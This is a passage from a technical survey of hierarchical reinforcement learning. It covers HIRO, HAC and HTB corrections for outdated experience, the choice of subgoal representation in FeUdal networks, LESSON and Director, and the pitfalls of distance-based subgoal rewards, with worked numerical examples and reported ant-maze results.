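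Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level agent of this kind called HIRO. Its manager expresses a subgoal g as a desired change in the robot's state. If the robot is in state s, the worker should bring it to s + g within c steps. After each action, which takes the robot to a new state s′, the worker earns

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance still to go. The agent then replaces g with s + g − s′, so that the target stays in the same place. If a robot at the 2-metre mark of a corridor has to move 5 metres forward and its first step takes it to the 3-metre mark, the worker earns −4 and the remaining subgoal is 4 metres.

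The worker therefore gets a useful signal at every step, even before the manager has learned to choose sensible subgoals.

### The ant and its obstacle courses

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which moves by applying torques to its joints. Many later papers have used their three courses:

- In Ant Maze, the robot has to reach the far end of a U-shaped corridor.
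- In Ant Push, a movable block stands in the way. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the passage and jams it, so the robot has to go round to the left and push the block to the right.
- In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

An attempt lasts 500 steps and succeeds if the robot ends within 5 units of the target.

These tasks are long, but their rewards are not sparse. At every step, the task reward is minus the straight-line distance to the target. This reward is misleading in the maze, whose two ends are 16 units apart in a straight line but about 48 along the corridor. Walking the first leg of the corridor increases the distance to the target from 16 to about 22.6, so the robot has to accept lower rewards for a while. Success on these tasks is only indirect evidence that an agent could find a rare reward.

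### How a record goes out of date

HIRO stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, which greatly reduces the number of steps the robot has to take. Each of the manager's records contains the starting state, the subgoal, the task reward collected over the next c steps, and the state after those steps.

Suppose the manager picks "the door", 3 metres ahead, early in training. The worker cannot steer yet, so the robot veers left and ends up against a wall. The record pairs the command "door" with a position at the wall. Later the worker learns to walk to the door reliably, but the manager keeps training on the old record and undervalues the command. The same subgoal leads to different results as the worker learns, which is called non-stationarity between levels. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, point to a second cause, the random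 actions the worker takes to explore.

Designers can avoid the problem in several ways. Dayan and Hinton's managers learned only from commands that the levels below had carried out, which wastes most early experience. An agent can also discard its records after every update, but then needs far more of them. Another option is to train the worker first and then freeze it. Nachum and colleagues tried this with 2 million steps of practice on random subgoals. It gave the best results on a simple task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, but worse results on the harder courses, because their stages call for different movements and a frozen worker can't adapt when the robot reaches a new part of the course.

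*Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) still describes this problem as a core challenge for hierarchies whose levels learn together.

### HIRO: find a command that explains the actions

HIRO keeps the old record but changes the subgoal in it. It looks for a subgoal that would make the current worker act as the old worker did. If the worker's exploration adds normally distributed noise to its chosen actions, the log-probability of the recorded actions under a candidate subgoal g̃ is, up to scale,

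log P(actions | g̃) = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖² + constant

Here aᵢ is the recorded action at step i, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state to pursue the candidate. HIRO adjusts the candidate at each step for the distance already covered. It scores ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that the robot achieved, and eight random ones centred on that change. It then stores the highest-scoring one.

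To see how the choice works, let c be 3 and let each action be a single number, the robot's speed to the left. In the failed trip to the door, the recorded actions were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the robot stopped against the wall after 1 metre. Three of the candidates might be:

| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's actions | Sum of squared differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door, 3 m ahead (original) | 0, 0, 0 | 2.26 | −1.13 |
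| 1 m to the left (place reached) | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 1.15 | −0.575 |
| 2.5 m to the left, behind the wall (random) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

HIRO picks the point behind the wall as the subgoal. The new record pairs this subgoal with a final position against the wall, which is where the current worker would end up if it tried to reach that point. The method works with any task reward because it does not change the recorded reward or final state.

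Nachum and colleagues also tried importance weighting, a standard correction that keeps the original subgoal. It multiplies each record's target by the probability of the recorded actions under the current worker, divided by their probability under the old one. This is correct on average but too noisy to be useful. If the current worker is half as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight is 1/1,024, and if it is twice as likely, the weight is 1,024.

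The table gives the average success rate of the best policy from each of ten runs. HIRO trained for 10 million steps.

| Method | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| HIRO, storing a subgoal near the place reached | 0% | 56% | 1% |
| Feudal networks (2017), rebuilt from their main components | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SNN4HRL, a manager using pre-trained skills | 0% | 2% | 0% |
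| VIME, a flat agent with an exploration bonus | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A flat version of HIRO's own learning algorithm made almost no progress either. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) attributed most of the gap between hierarchical and flat agents on such tasks to exploration. HIRO still did quite well without any correction, so the correction accounts for only part of its lead. The correction mattered mainly on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

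### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: treat the result as the command

Levy and colleagues independently developed Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) at about the same time. When the worker misses its subgoal, HAC replaces that subgoal in the record with the place the robot reached. If the manager sent the robot to the door but it ended up beside the wall, HAC records the spot beside the wall as the subgoal. The manager therefore learns as though the worker were already fully trained, and the record stays valid as the worker improves because a competent worker could reach that spot.

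The manager's reward is −1 for each decision until the robot reaches the final goal, and 0 on arrival. HAC also applies ordinary hindsight relabeling to that final goal, at every level. If five decisions take the office robot to the photocopier instead of the loading bay, the relabeled copy treats the photocopier as the final goal and gives the first four decisions a reward of −1 and the last a reward of 0. Because HAC's manager takes the final goal as an input, it can learn from this copy how to put subgoals in sequence, and can use this when it has to find the loading bay.

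The same procedure works with more than two levels. In the three-level agents, each of the two lower levels had up to ten attempts to reach its goal, so one decision at the top could cover 100 basic actions.

Levy and colleagues tested agents with one, two and three levels on grid mazes, a pendulum, a robot arm and two ant tasks. On every task, three-level agents did better than two-level agents, which did better than one-level agents. The one-level agents also used hindsight relabeling, which makes this comparison fairer than many earlier ones. The rewards were sparse, unlike those on HIRO's ant courses.

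The two-level version clearly beat HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and one ant task. But HIRO had no hindsight relabeling of goals at either level, so the result doesn't show which correction for outdated records is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabeling methods on a U-shaped ant maze and found the opposite order. Both HIRO's and HAC's relabeling sped up learning, but HIRO's did better. The comparison averaged about five runs and was part of the paper's argument for a refinement of HIRO's correction.

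### Where the corrections break

HAC's correction requires the manager's reward to depend only on where the robot ends up. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, give the example of two workers that reach the same place but collect task rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. Changing the recorded command does not remove that difference. If the office robot once fell down the stairs and damaged itself, relabeling the trip as a successful command to reach the bottom would keep the penalty in the record, although the worker may since have learned to walk down. Reward also adds up along the path in the ant courses, which may be one reason HIRO did so badly there when it stored subgoals near the place reached.

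HAC's relabeling also makes lucky outcomes look reliable. If the robot slips to a spot that it could rarely reach on purpose, the relabeled record makes it seem that commanding that spot reliably gets the robot there. Relabeled commands also cover only places that the worker can reach in the time allowed, so the manager learns nothing from them about more distant subgoals and may overrate those subgoals. Levy and colleagues therefore added a penalty for some missed subgoals.

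In both methods, the manager also keeps to a subgoal even after a chance event has made it pointless, a weakness that Kaelbling saw in feudal managers. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid with random moves in which an agent that finished each subtask before choosing another needed 12 steps on average. Letting the same manager choose again at every step reduced the average to 11, and training the manager to choose at every step reduced it to 8.

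HIRO's weakness is that the manager may learn about the wrong subgoal. In the example above, the manager learns from the relabeled record what happens when it sends the robot behind the wall, but gets no direct information about "the door", the command it needs to re-evaluate. Across 16 trained agents that used this kind of relabeling, Liu and Jing found that only 27.9% of the relabeled training examples kept their original subgoal. There may also be no candidate subgoal that explains the recorded actions well.

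Their alternative, HTB, uses the fact that the effect of a basic action does not depend on the command behind it. If the robot took action a in state s, arrived in s′ and earned task reward r, that record stays valid however much the worker changes. With t steps left before the manager's next decision, HTB estimates the value of a subgoal g from

Q_t(s, g, a) = E [ r + V_{t−1}(s′, g′) ]

where g′ is the same target seen from s′. When t is 1, the discounted value of the manager's next choice replaces the last term. The value of asking for g is then Q_t for the action that the current worker would take. This allows the manager to re-evaluate "the door" from old records, provided that some of them contain actions similar to the ones the worker would take now.

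HTB gives these one-step updates a weight of 5% and uses longer returns with relabeling for the other 95%. On Ant Fall, it succeeded in 32.8% of attempts after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own implementation of HIRO. Removing the one-step updates lowered HTB's success rate by about 19 percentage points. Each figure comes from five runs, and the 95% interval for HTB's lead over HIRO is 9 to 39 points. Both agents did worse than the 66% first reported for HIRO, although that figure used the best policy from each run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that HTB improves on this implementation than that it improves on HIRO at its best.

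Relabeling can also lower performance. Liu and Jing tested HTB on simpler tasks in which the agent had to reach a target. In one version with sparse rewards, it succeeded 96% of the time without relabeling and 32% with it. Relabeling lowered the average success rate in 60 of the 64 settings they compared on these tasks. On Ant Push and Ant Fall, whether relabeling helped depended on the weight given to the one-step updates. These results, along with HIRO's good results without a correction, suggest that outdated records matter less on easy tasks than the theory implies, and that a correction should be tested on each new task.

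### Learning at two speeds

Another approach is to make the manager learn slowly enough for the worker to keep up. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025; published in a journal in October 2026), Manenti and Iannelli proved that this works for a simple feudal agent in which both levels use Q-learning. The manager picks a goal every T steps and learns from the task reward collected in between, while the worker learns from a reward the designer chooses.

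Let α be the worker's learning rate and β the manager's. Both shrink during training, slowly enough that learning never stalls but fast enough for random errors to average out. The ratio β/α must also shrink towards zero, so that the manager is almost fixed relative to the worker. The worker's estimates then settle on the best response to the manager's current choices, and the manager learns as if the worker had already finished learning. HAC has to simulate a competent worker when training its manager, whereas here the manager learns alongside an actual worker that is close to its best.

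Under these conditions, the Q-values of both levels stay bounded and converge with probability 1 to values that are optimal for each level given the other. The proof also needs several other assumptions:

- The sets of states, actions and goals are finite, and rewards are bounded.
- The agent learns on-policy, from data that its current policies have just produced.
- The policies change smoothly with the Q-values. Choosing actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their values qualifies, but the common rule of taking the best action except for occasional random ones does not.
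- Both levels try every choice infinitely often in every state, but gradually settle on the best one. A further technical condition keeps the values from growing without limit.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover HIRO or HAC, which use neural networks and stored experience. Its on-policy condition excludes the old records that those methods are designed to correct. The proof shows that two levels can learn together without destabilising each other, but it doesn't show that they can safely reuse old experience.

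It also does not guarantee speed. In Manenti and Iannelli's experiments, the two learning rates eventually shrink like n^−0.6 and n^−0.8, where n is the number of updates, so their ratio falls only tenfold when n grows 100,000-fold. On a small grid with several rooms, the agent reached the same total reward as flat Q-learning. Raising the manager's learning rate made the agent converge faster up to a point, but too high a rate kept it from reaching the best policy, as the theory would suggest.

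After the goal moved to another room, an agent that had already trained for 5,000 episodes on the old goal converged in about 6,816 episodes, compared with 8,620 for one that started from scratch. The earlier training saved about 1,800 episodes, so it would take at least three such new goals for the total savings to exceed the original 5,000 episodes.

Manenti and Iannelli interpret the result of learning as the solution to a game between the manager and the worker. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by its own measure if the other stays the same. It is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that the manager, as leader, makes the best choice given how the worker will respond.

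Neither kind of equilibrium guarantees the best behaviour for the task, because the worker may be maximising something other than the task return. Suppose the building where the worker falls down the stairs to collect its subgoal reward also has a slow lift. Walking carefully down the stairs would give a task return of 1, taking the lift would give 0.5, and falling would give −5. The manager's best choice is the lift, because the worker would fall if sent down the stairs. Neither the manager nor the worker can then improve its own return by changing its policy alone, so the robot never takes the careful walk, even though that would be best for the task.

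## The space in which subgoals are expressed, 2017 to 2026

The manager in a goal-conditioned hierarchy picks a list of numbers. A function f, which turns any state into such a list, gives the numbers their meaning. If the manager picks g, the worker usually earns

r = −‖f(s′) − g‖

The subgoal space is the set of possible lists. The choice of f therefore determines which subgoals the manager can set and what the worker is rewarded for. If f keeps only the office robot's position on the floor plan, the manager can send the robot to the double doors but can't require it to arrive upright or carrying a parcel.

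### Coordinates and complete states

The simplest subgoal space uses coordinates. The manager chooses only two numbers, and nearly every choice inside the building is a real place. But a designer has to know in advance that position is what matters, and the robot has to be told its position, information that a robot with only a camera doesn't receive.

A subgoal expressed as a complete state or camera image leaves nothing out, but most possible subgoals of this kind are useless. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, note that earlier methods often needed extra steps to check that proposed subgoals were realistic and reachable. The worker also loses reward for failing to match irrelevant details, such as the time on a clock beside the double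 doors.

In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) compared these choices on the ant courses used to test HIRO. Managers that set complete observations as targets performed far worse than managers that used x and y coordinates. In most later work, researchers try to learn a code that is as short as coordinates but doesn't need a designer to choose it.

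### Directions in a learned space

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent whose manager learns its own code and sets directions in it instead of destinations. Let z be the code of the current state. At every step the manager outputs a direction g, and the worker's subgoal reward is

rᴵ = (1/c) Σ cos(zₜ − zₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

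The sum runs over the last c steps, with c = 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the code has moved exactly in the requested direction, 0 if at right angles to it, and −1 if in the opposite direction. It ignores distance, so a tiny shift in the right direction gets the same reward as a large one. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the code in a given direction more reliably than it can move the code to an arbitrary point, and because one direction can be useful in many places.

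The manager does not learn from the worker's reward. Its update is

change in g ∝ (R − V) × ∇ cos(zₜ₊c − zₜ, gₜ)

where R is the task return that followed, V is the return the manager expected, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the manager's parameters. Suppose the manager asked for east and the code moved north-east. If the return was better than expected, the update turns the manager's future choice in that situation towards north-east. If it was worse, the update turns it away.

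The worker maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the return from the task reward, Rᴵ is the return from the subgoal reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This departs from Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding, which would keep the task reward from the worker. A version trained on the subgoal reward alone did worse than the full agent but better than the other variants in the same comparison, including one whose subgoals were destinations instead of directions.

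On Montezuma's Revenge, the hierarchical agent passed 400 points in under 200 million steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. The flat agent took over 300 million steps to reach 400 points. Two of the manager's learned subgoals roughly corresponded to the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and colleagues had supplied by hand. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subgoals, because the manager used a discount of 0.999 and the flat agent 0.99, which made the manager's effective horizon ten times as long. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* that giving the worker task reward makes it unclear how much the manager contributes.

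### When every state has the same code

Training the code on the subgoal reward as well can cause a failure known as representation collapse. Suppose each subgoal is the code of some target state, so that the worker earns −‖f(s′) − f(target)‖. The highest possible reward is 0. If the network maps every state to the point (0, 0), the worker earns that reward at every step and for every target, even if the robot never moves.

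Vezhnevets and colleagues guard against such trivial solutions by treating the codes as fixed when they compute the manager's update, so the network can improve the cosine only by changing the direction it outputs. But this doesn't determine what the codes should contain. Nachum and colleagues call codes learned this way "under-defined", because some subtasks may have no subgoal that expresses them.

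### How much return a code can cost

Suppose a robot has to close its gripper to pick up a key, but the subgoals encode only the robot's position. The manager can send the robot to the key but cannot set a subgoal of holding it, even if the manager receives the full state and can detect that the key is still on the floor. The worker also gets no extra reward for picking it up.

Nachum and colleagues put a limit on the damage. They compare the best manager that is restricted to subgoals with one that could directly choose any behaviour lasting c steps. The loss is the largest gap between their returns from any starting state. The bound requires that, for every state and every such behaviour, some subgoal makes the worker produce nearly the same future states. Let ε be the largest mismatch, where 0 means identical probabilities for the future states and 1 means no overlap. It is a weighted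 average over the c steps in which the last step counts most. Then

loss ≤ 2γ R_max ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)]

where R_max is the largest reward in a single step. With γ = 0.99, c = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about 2,071ε. No return can exceed 100 in that case, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.05. In the key example, ε is 1 if the worker never closes its gripper, and the bound guarantees nothing.

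The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Two walks to the same spot count as a complete mismatch if they leave the robot's legs in different positions, so a code made up of x and y coordinates fails the condition, although it worked best in the experiments. The bound concerns the best possible manager and worker, so it can't be used to predict how quickly an agent will learn.

In practice, it suggests how to train a code. A second network uses the current state and the next c actions to predict where the robot will end up in the subgoal space. Training pulls the codes of the states that actually follow towards this prediction and pushes the codes of randomly chosen states away from it, which prevents collapse. Given a small top-down image instead of the robot's coordinates, the method still learned a code that closely resembled x and y. When the robot had to push a block through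 a maze, the code mostly tracked the block. Except on tasks with a simple point-like robot, this was the only learned code in the comparison that came close to the coordinates.

### Slow features and travel times

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, use a simpler objective. Their method, LESSON, looks for features that change little from one step to the next but a lot over the c steps between the manager's decisions. It minimises the average of

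‖f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖² + max(0, m − ‖f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊c)‖²)

The first term alone would favor a collapsed code. The second adds a penalty when the squared distance in the code between states c steps apart is less than the margin m. If c is 10, a collapsed code has a loss of m. A code that moves evenly along a straight corridor can have a loss of only m/100, because each step covers a tenth of the ten-step distance and the loss uses squared distances.

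Li and colleagues use a chain of 64 positions, each numbered in binary, to illustrate why slow features help exploration. The last digit flips with every move, so a worker told to change it needs only one step. Changing the first digit can require crossing half the chain. Managers that could set only the last digit explored worst, and those with LESSON's slow feature explored best. Slow features are closely related to the smooth eigenvectors that eigenoptions follow.

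In the ant maze, LESSON succeeded every time after 1.5 million steps, less than half the training that Nachum and colleagues' code needed. But that maze rewarded the robot at every step. In *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021), LESSON failed on sparse-reward tasks despite its good subgoal space, because its manager had no incentive to explore. An agent with such an incentive did much better.

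Other methods base the code on travel time, since straight-line distance through a wall is a misleading reward. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a code ψ so that

‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖ = the smallest number of steps from s to g

No such code can make straight-line distance match travel time everywhere. In a corridor around a square courtyard, for example, neighbouring corners might be one minute apart and opposite corners two. A point one minute from each of two opposite corners must be coded exactly halfway between them, so the other two corners would share a code although they are two minutes apart. Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions, while a robot can drop off a loading dock much faster than it can drive back up the ramp.

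G4RL, from *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025), learns its code from a graph of visited states. The more often the agent has moved between two states, the more similar their codes should be. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, notes that the graph's links have no direction, so the method is designed for environments where the agent can undo its moves. The method also roughly doubles training time, though this can be reduced.

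*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) avoids both geometric problems by describing each goal as the list of travel times to it from every other state. This is enough information for an optimal goal-reaching policy, but more accurate travel times don't necessarily improve behaviour. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced flat agents' learned estimates of travel times in mazes with exact values. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the other three did not all favour the exact values. Describing the agent's position in more detail, using fixed sine and cosine waves, raised one agent's success rate in a large ant maze from 32% to 84%. These agents had no manager, so the test doesn't show which goal representations are easiest for a manager to choose from.

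### Compact codes, and codes that keep changing

Hafner and colleagues built an agent called Director that learns from camera images. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and summarises each situation in 1,024 numbers. A second network compresses this summary into eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and learns to reconstruct the summary from them, which it couldn't do if every situation got the same symbols. Every eight steps, the manager sets a subgoal by picking one of the 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, combinations of symbols. When the manager had to choose the 1,024 continuous numbers directly, the agent still did well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser.

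Director trains its code and its policies at the same time, which creates a moving target. Suppose the code (3, 1) means "the double doors" early in training and "the photocopier" later. The manager's old experience with (3, 1) is now about the wrong place, even if the worker's skills have not changed at all. The worker has the same problem, because its inputs and rewards change meaning. Zhou and Kao warn that this can slow and destabilise training. Director reduces the problem for the worker by translating the eight symbols back into a 1,024-number summary g before the worker receives them. The worker's reward is

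r = (g · s′) / m²

where s′ is the summary of the new state and m is the length of the longer of the two vectors. A summary that points in the right direction but is only half as long as the goal therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The manager's choices still depend on the changing code, but it trains on fresh experience imagined by the world model, so it has no old decisions to correct.

Director learned to cross four ant mazes using a first-person camera and a reward only at the goal. A flat agent with the same kind of world model learned to cross only the smallest. Director's worker received no task reward, so the objection to FeUdal Networks does not apply to it. The code contributed to this success, but the agent also needed a bonus that encouraged the manager to pick unfamiliar goals.

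The learned codes can represent more than position. In Crafter, a survival game that shows the player's inventory on the screen, the manager chose goals whose images contained more wood and stone in the inventory. Such a code could also represent "holding the key", if the compression preserves the key. But each goal still describes a whole situation, and Hafner and colleagues suggest letting future managers specify only the parts that matter.

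### Enough to judge a goal, too little to reach it

A code can also leave out information that the worker needs to act. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. The value of being at s when the goal is g depends only on the distance |s − g|. If the code contains only this distance, goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same code, so the worker can't tell which way to go.

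HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns from recorded behaviour, takes its subgoal code from a network trained to predict values. Hyeon and colleagues gave two workers perfect subgoals in tasks where a robot arm moves cubes. The worker with a value-based code succeeded much less often than the one whose code was trained along with its policy. The second code doesn't collapse into being the same for every goal, because the worker learns by predicting good recorded actions and a collapsed code would make those predictions worse. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), letting the policies help train the code improved results on mazes only slightly. A worker in a maze mostly needs to know where a subgoal is, so a value-based code may leave out less of what the worker needs than it does with cubes.

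### Subgoals made of objects

When a scene contains several objects, a subgoal that changes all of them at once can be as hard as the original task. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) represents each state as a set of objects. The agent learns from recorded behaviour of a simulated robot arm moving cubes. A diffusion model generates several candidate subgoals by gradually removing noise. The agent discards those that its value function rates as too far away and picks the remaining one closest to the final goal.

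The diffusion model matters because recordings differ. If the red cube moves first in some and the blue cube moves first in others, a model that outputs a single average may place both cubes partway, which no recording shows. With three cubes in the scene, subgoals from the averaging version changed almost three cubes on average. Although training did not explicitly encourage small changes, subgoals from the diffusion model changed an average of 1.36 cubes when the task was to rearrange them and 1.04 when it was to stack them.

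The table gives success rates with three cubes. The flat agent has the same worker and value function as the full method and also represents the scene as objects.

| Task | Flat agent | Averaged subgoals | Diffusion subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging, exact positions given | 51.5% | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| Stacking, exact positions given | 29.0% | 9.0% | 43.5% |
| Rearranging, from camera images | 25.0% | 55.5% | 64.3% |

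The last row is the hardest task, and HIQL scored 0% on it. A flat agent that did not represent the scene as objects also scored 0%, so HIQL's failure is not evidence against hierarchy. Representing the scene as objects was enough to raise the flat agent's score to 25%, and averaged subgoals also produced most of the further gain. But in stacking, averaged subgoals were worse than using no subgoals.

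The agent could also handle more cubes than it had trained on, though less reliably. With six cubes and exact positions, it succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the flat agent. From images, it succeeded 9.5% of the time, compared with 1.5%. Working from images requires a separate network to find the objects. The generated subgoals sometimes contained the same cube twice, once where it was and once where it should go.

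## Workers that earn the subgoal reward without helping the task, 2017 to 2026

Even when the manager picks a sensible subgoal, the worker may earn its reward without helping the task. This happens when a code collapses, when skills differ only in the angle of an arm, or when an agent can collect milestones repeatedly. It can also happen with the most common subgoal reward, the negative distance to the subgoal.

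### Waiting at the wall

Distance rewards are popular because they let the worker learn before it can reach any subgoal, according to *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (2022). HIRO used one, and *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) does too. These rewards cause problems when something blocks the straight line to the subgoal.

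Suppose a worker stands at (0, 0) on a grid and its subgoal is at (2, 0). A wall fills the column x = 1 from y = 0, the bottom edge of the grid, to y = 4. After each step, the worker's reward is minus its distance to the subgoal, counted in squares and ignoring the wall. If it stays still, it gets −2 every step. The shortest way round takes 12 steps (five up, two across and five down), and the distances after each step are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

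| How the rewards are added up | Waiting | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, no discount | −20 | −45 |
| Unlimited run, discount 0.9 | −20 | −30 |
| Unlimited run, discount 0.99 | −200 | −44 |

Waiting is the best policy for this reward over ten steps, and also over an unlimited run with a discount factor of 0.9, so more exploration would not help. The detour becomes better only when the discount factor is above about 0.945 or, without discounting, when the attempt lasts at least 24 steps, twice as long as the walk.

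At a discount of 0.99, the detour is the best policy, but the worker may never find it. Climbing three squares and coming back earns less than waiting, so the worker has to try most of the route before it sees any benefit. Waiting is therefore a local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse. Shortening the worker's horizon makes waiting the best policy overall. Designers often choose short horizons because short tasks are easier to learn.

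A good manager can lead the worker around the wall by choosing the subgoals (0, 5), then (2, 5), then (2, 0), since the worker can reach each one in a straight line from where it is. But the manager learns this from the task reward, which is rare.

### Rewarding progress, arrival or travel time

In *HRL4IN* (2019), a method for mobile robots with arms, the worker's reward is the reduction in distance at each step. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the detour beats waiting once the attempt lasts 11 steps. With discounting, the change makes no difference over an unlimited run. If D₀ is the starting distance and C is the discounted sum of the distances after each step, the worker's total is

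D₀ − (1 − γ)C

This ranks all behaviours exactly as the plain distance reward does. At a discount of 0.9, waiting earns 0 and the detour about −1.

Another remedy is to reward the worker only for reaching the subgoal. The worker in *MGHRL* (2019) has a limited number of steps and gets −1 per step until it reaches the subgoal, when it gets 0, so waiting has no advantage. But if the limit is below 12 steps, every behaviour in the grid earns the same reward, and with a limit of exactly 12, a worker that picks among four moves at random succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. Hindsight relabeling makes this easier, although at first the worker can learn from it only about places on its own side of the wall.

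*Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) keeps the distance reward and subtracts a penalty at every step, equal to a weight λ times the final distance divided by the starting distance. If the worker in the grid has 12 steps, waiting earns a total of −24 − 12λ and the detour earns −46, so the detour is better when λ is above about 1.8. With only ten steps, both behaviours end two squares from the subgoal, so the penalty is the same for both. Luo and colleagues' agent outperformed HIRO, but they also changed how the manager learns, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the worker's reward.

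The most direct remedy is to measure distance in travel time. The worker in the grid starts 12 steps from its subgoal, and every step of the detour brings it one step closer. Over ten steps, the distance penalties now total 120 if the worker waits and 65 if it takes the detour.

But the agent has to learn these travel times. G4RL, which Zhang describes, adds a term to the plain distance reward that is larger when the worker appears close to the subgoal in the agent's graph of visited states. If the agent has never gone round the wall, the graph contains no route between the two sides. The training target is also zero for every pair of states without a direct link, whether they are 2 or 200 steps apart, so any guidance over longer distances depends on how the network generalises. Adding the term clearly improved HIRO in the ant maze.

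### Two attempts that repel each other

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, try to escape local optima without learning travel times. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt gets a single reward at the end:

r′ = 1 if the final state s is close enough to the goal g, and otherwise min [0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)]

Here d is distance, and ḡ is where the other attempt ended. The agent is rewarded for ending near the goal and, up to a limit, for ending far from ḡ.

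Suppose one attempt in the grid waits at (0, 0) and the other ends three squares up, at (0, 3). The plain distance rewards would be −2 and −5. Under the new rule, the second attempt gets −5 + 3 = −2. It would get the same reward anywhere else in that column, up to the top of the wall, so climbing no longer lowers its reward. If it reached (2, 5), beyond the wall, its reward would rise to 0.

But the attempt that waited also gets 0, because its sibling ended three squares away, and training on it would teach the agent to wait. The algorithm therefore always trains on the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It trains on the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended within ε of each other. Once the agent reaches the goal regularly, ḡ is usually at the goal. The two distances then cancel, so a failed attempt gets about 0, as it would under the original sparse reward.

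Trott and colleagues tested the method on a maze with a simple point-like agent, and on a U-shaped maze with the ant robot and a two-level hierarchy. They ran each method five times. The table gives the number of runs that found the goal:

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Hindsight relabeling | 1 | 3 |
| Bonus for surprising outcomes | 1 | 2 |
| Plain distance reward | 0 | 0 |

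In the ant maze, Sibling Rivalry trained only the manager. The worker kept a plain distance reward over periods of 20 steps, too short to justify the detour in the grid above. The ant still got round the wall because the manager could guide it with subgoals placed within 5 units in each direction. The experiment shows that a better reward for the manager can make up for a shortsighted worker, but it doesn't test the method on workers.

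A distance reward can also mislead an agent where there are no walls. In another test, a flat agent had to copy a picture by switching pixels on a 13-by-13 grid, and the distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, switching on a random pixel usually increased the distance, so with a plain distance reward the agent learned never to switch any. Sibling Rivalry and hindsight relabeling both avoided this.

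The method's main weakness is the choice of ε. The agent explores too much and progresses slowly if ε is too small, and gets stuck as it does with plain distance rewards if ε is too large. Trott and colleagues found that the range of values that work narrows as the distance becomes more misleading. The method also requires pairs of complete attempts. Using it for a worker would mean repeating subgoals from the same point midway through a task, although in two tests it still worked when the paired attempts started in different places.

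### Reaching the subgoal in the wrong state

A worker can also reach its subgoal in a state from which the next subgoal is hard to reach. *Hierarchies of Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation* (2021) rewards its worker only for reaching the subgoal, and notes that the best such worker is only recursively optimal, meaning that it does each subtask as well as possible without regard to what comes after. A hierarchically optimal agent gets the best result for the whole task that its hierarchy allows. If the office robot could take two extra steps to line up with the stairs and save ten on the way down, a recursively optimal worker would not take them.

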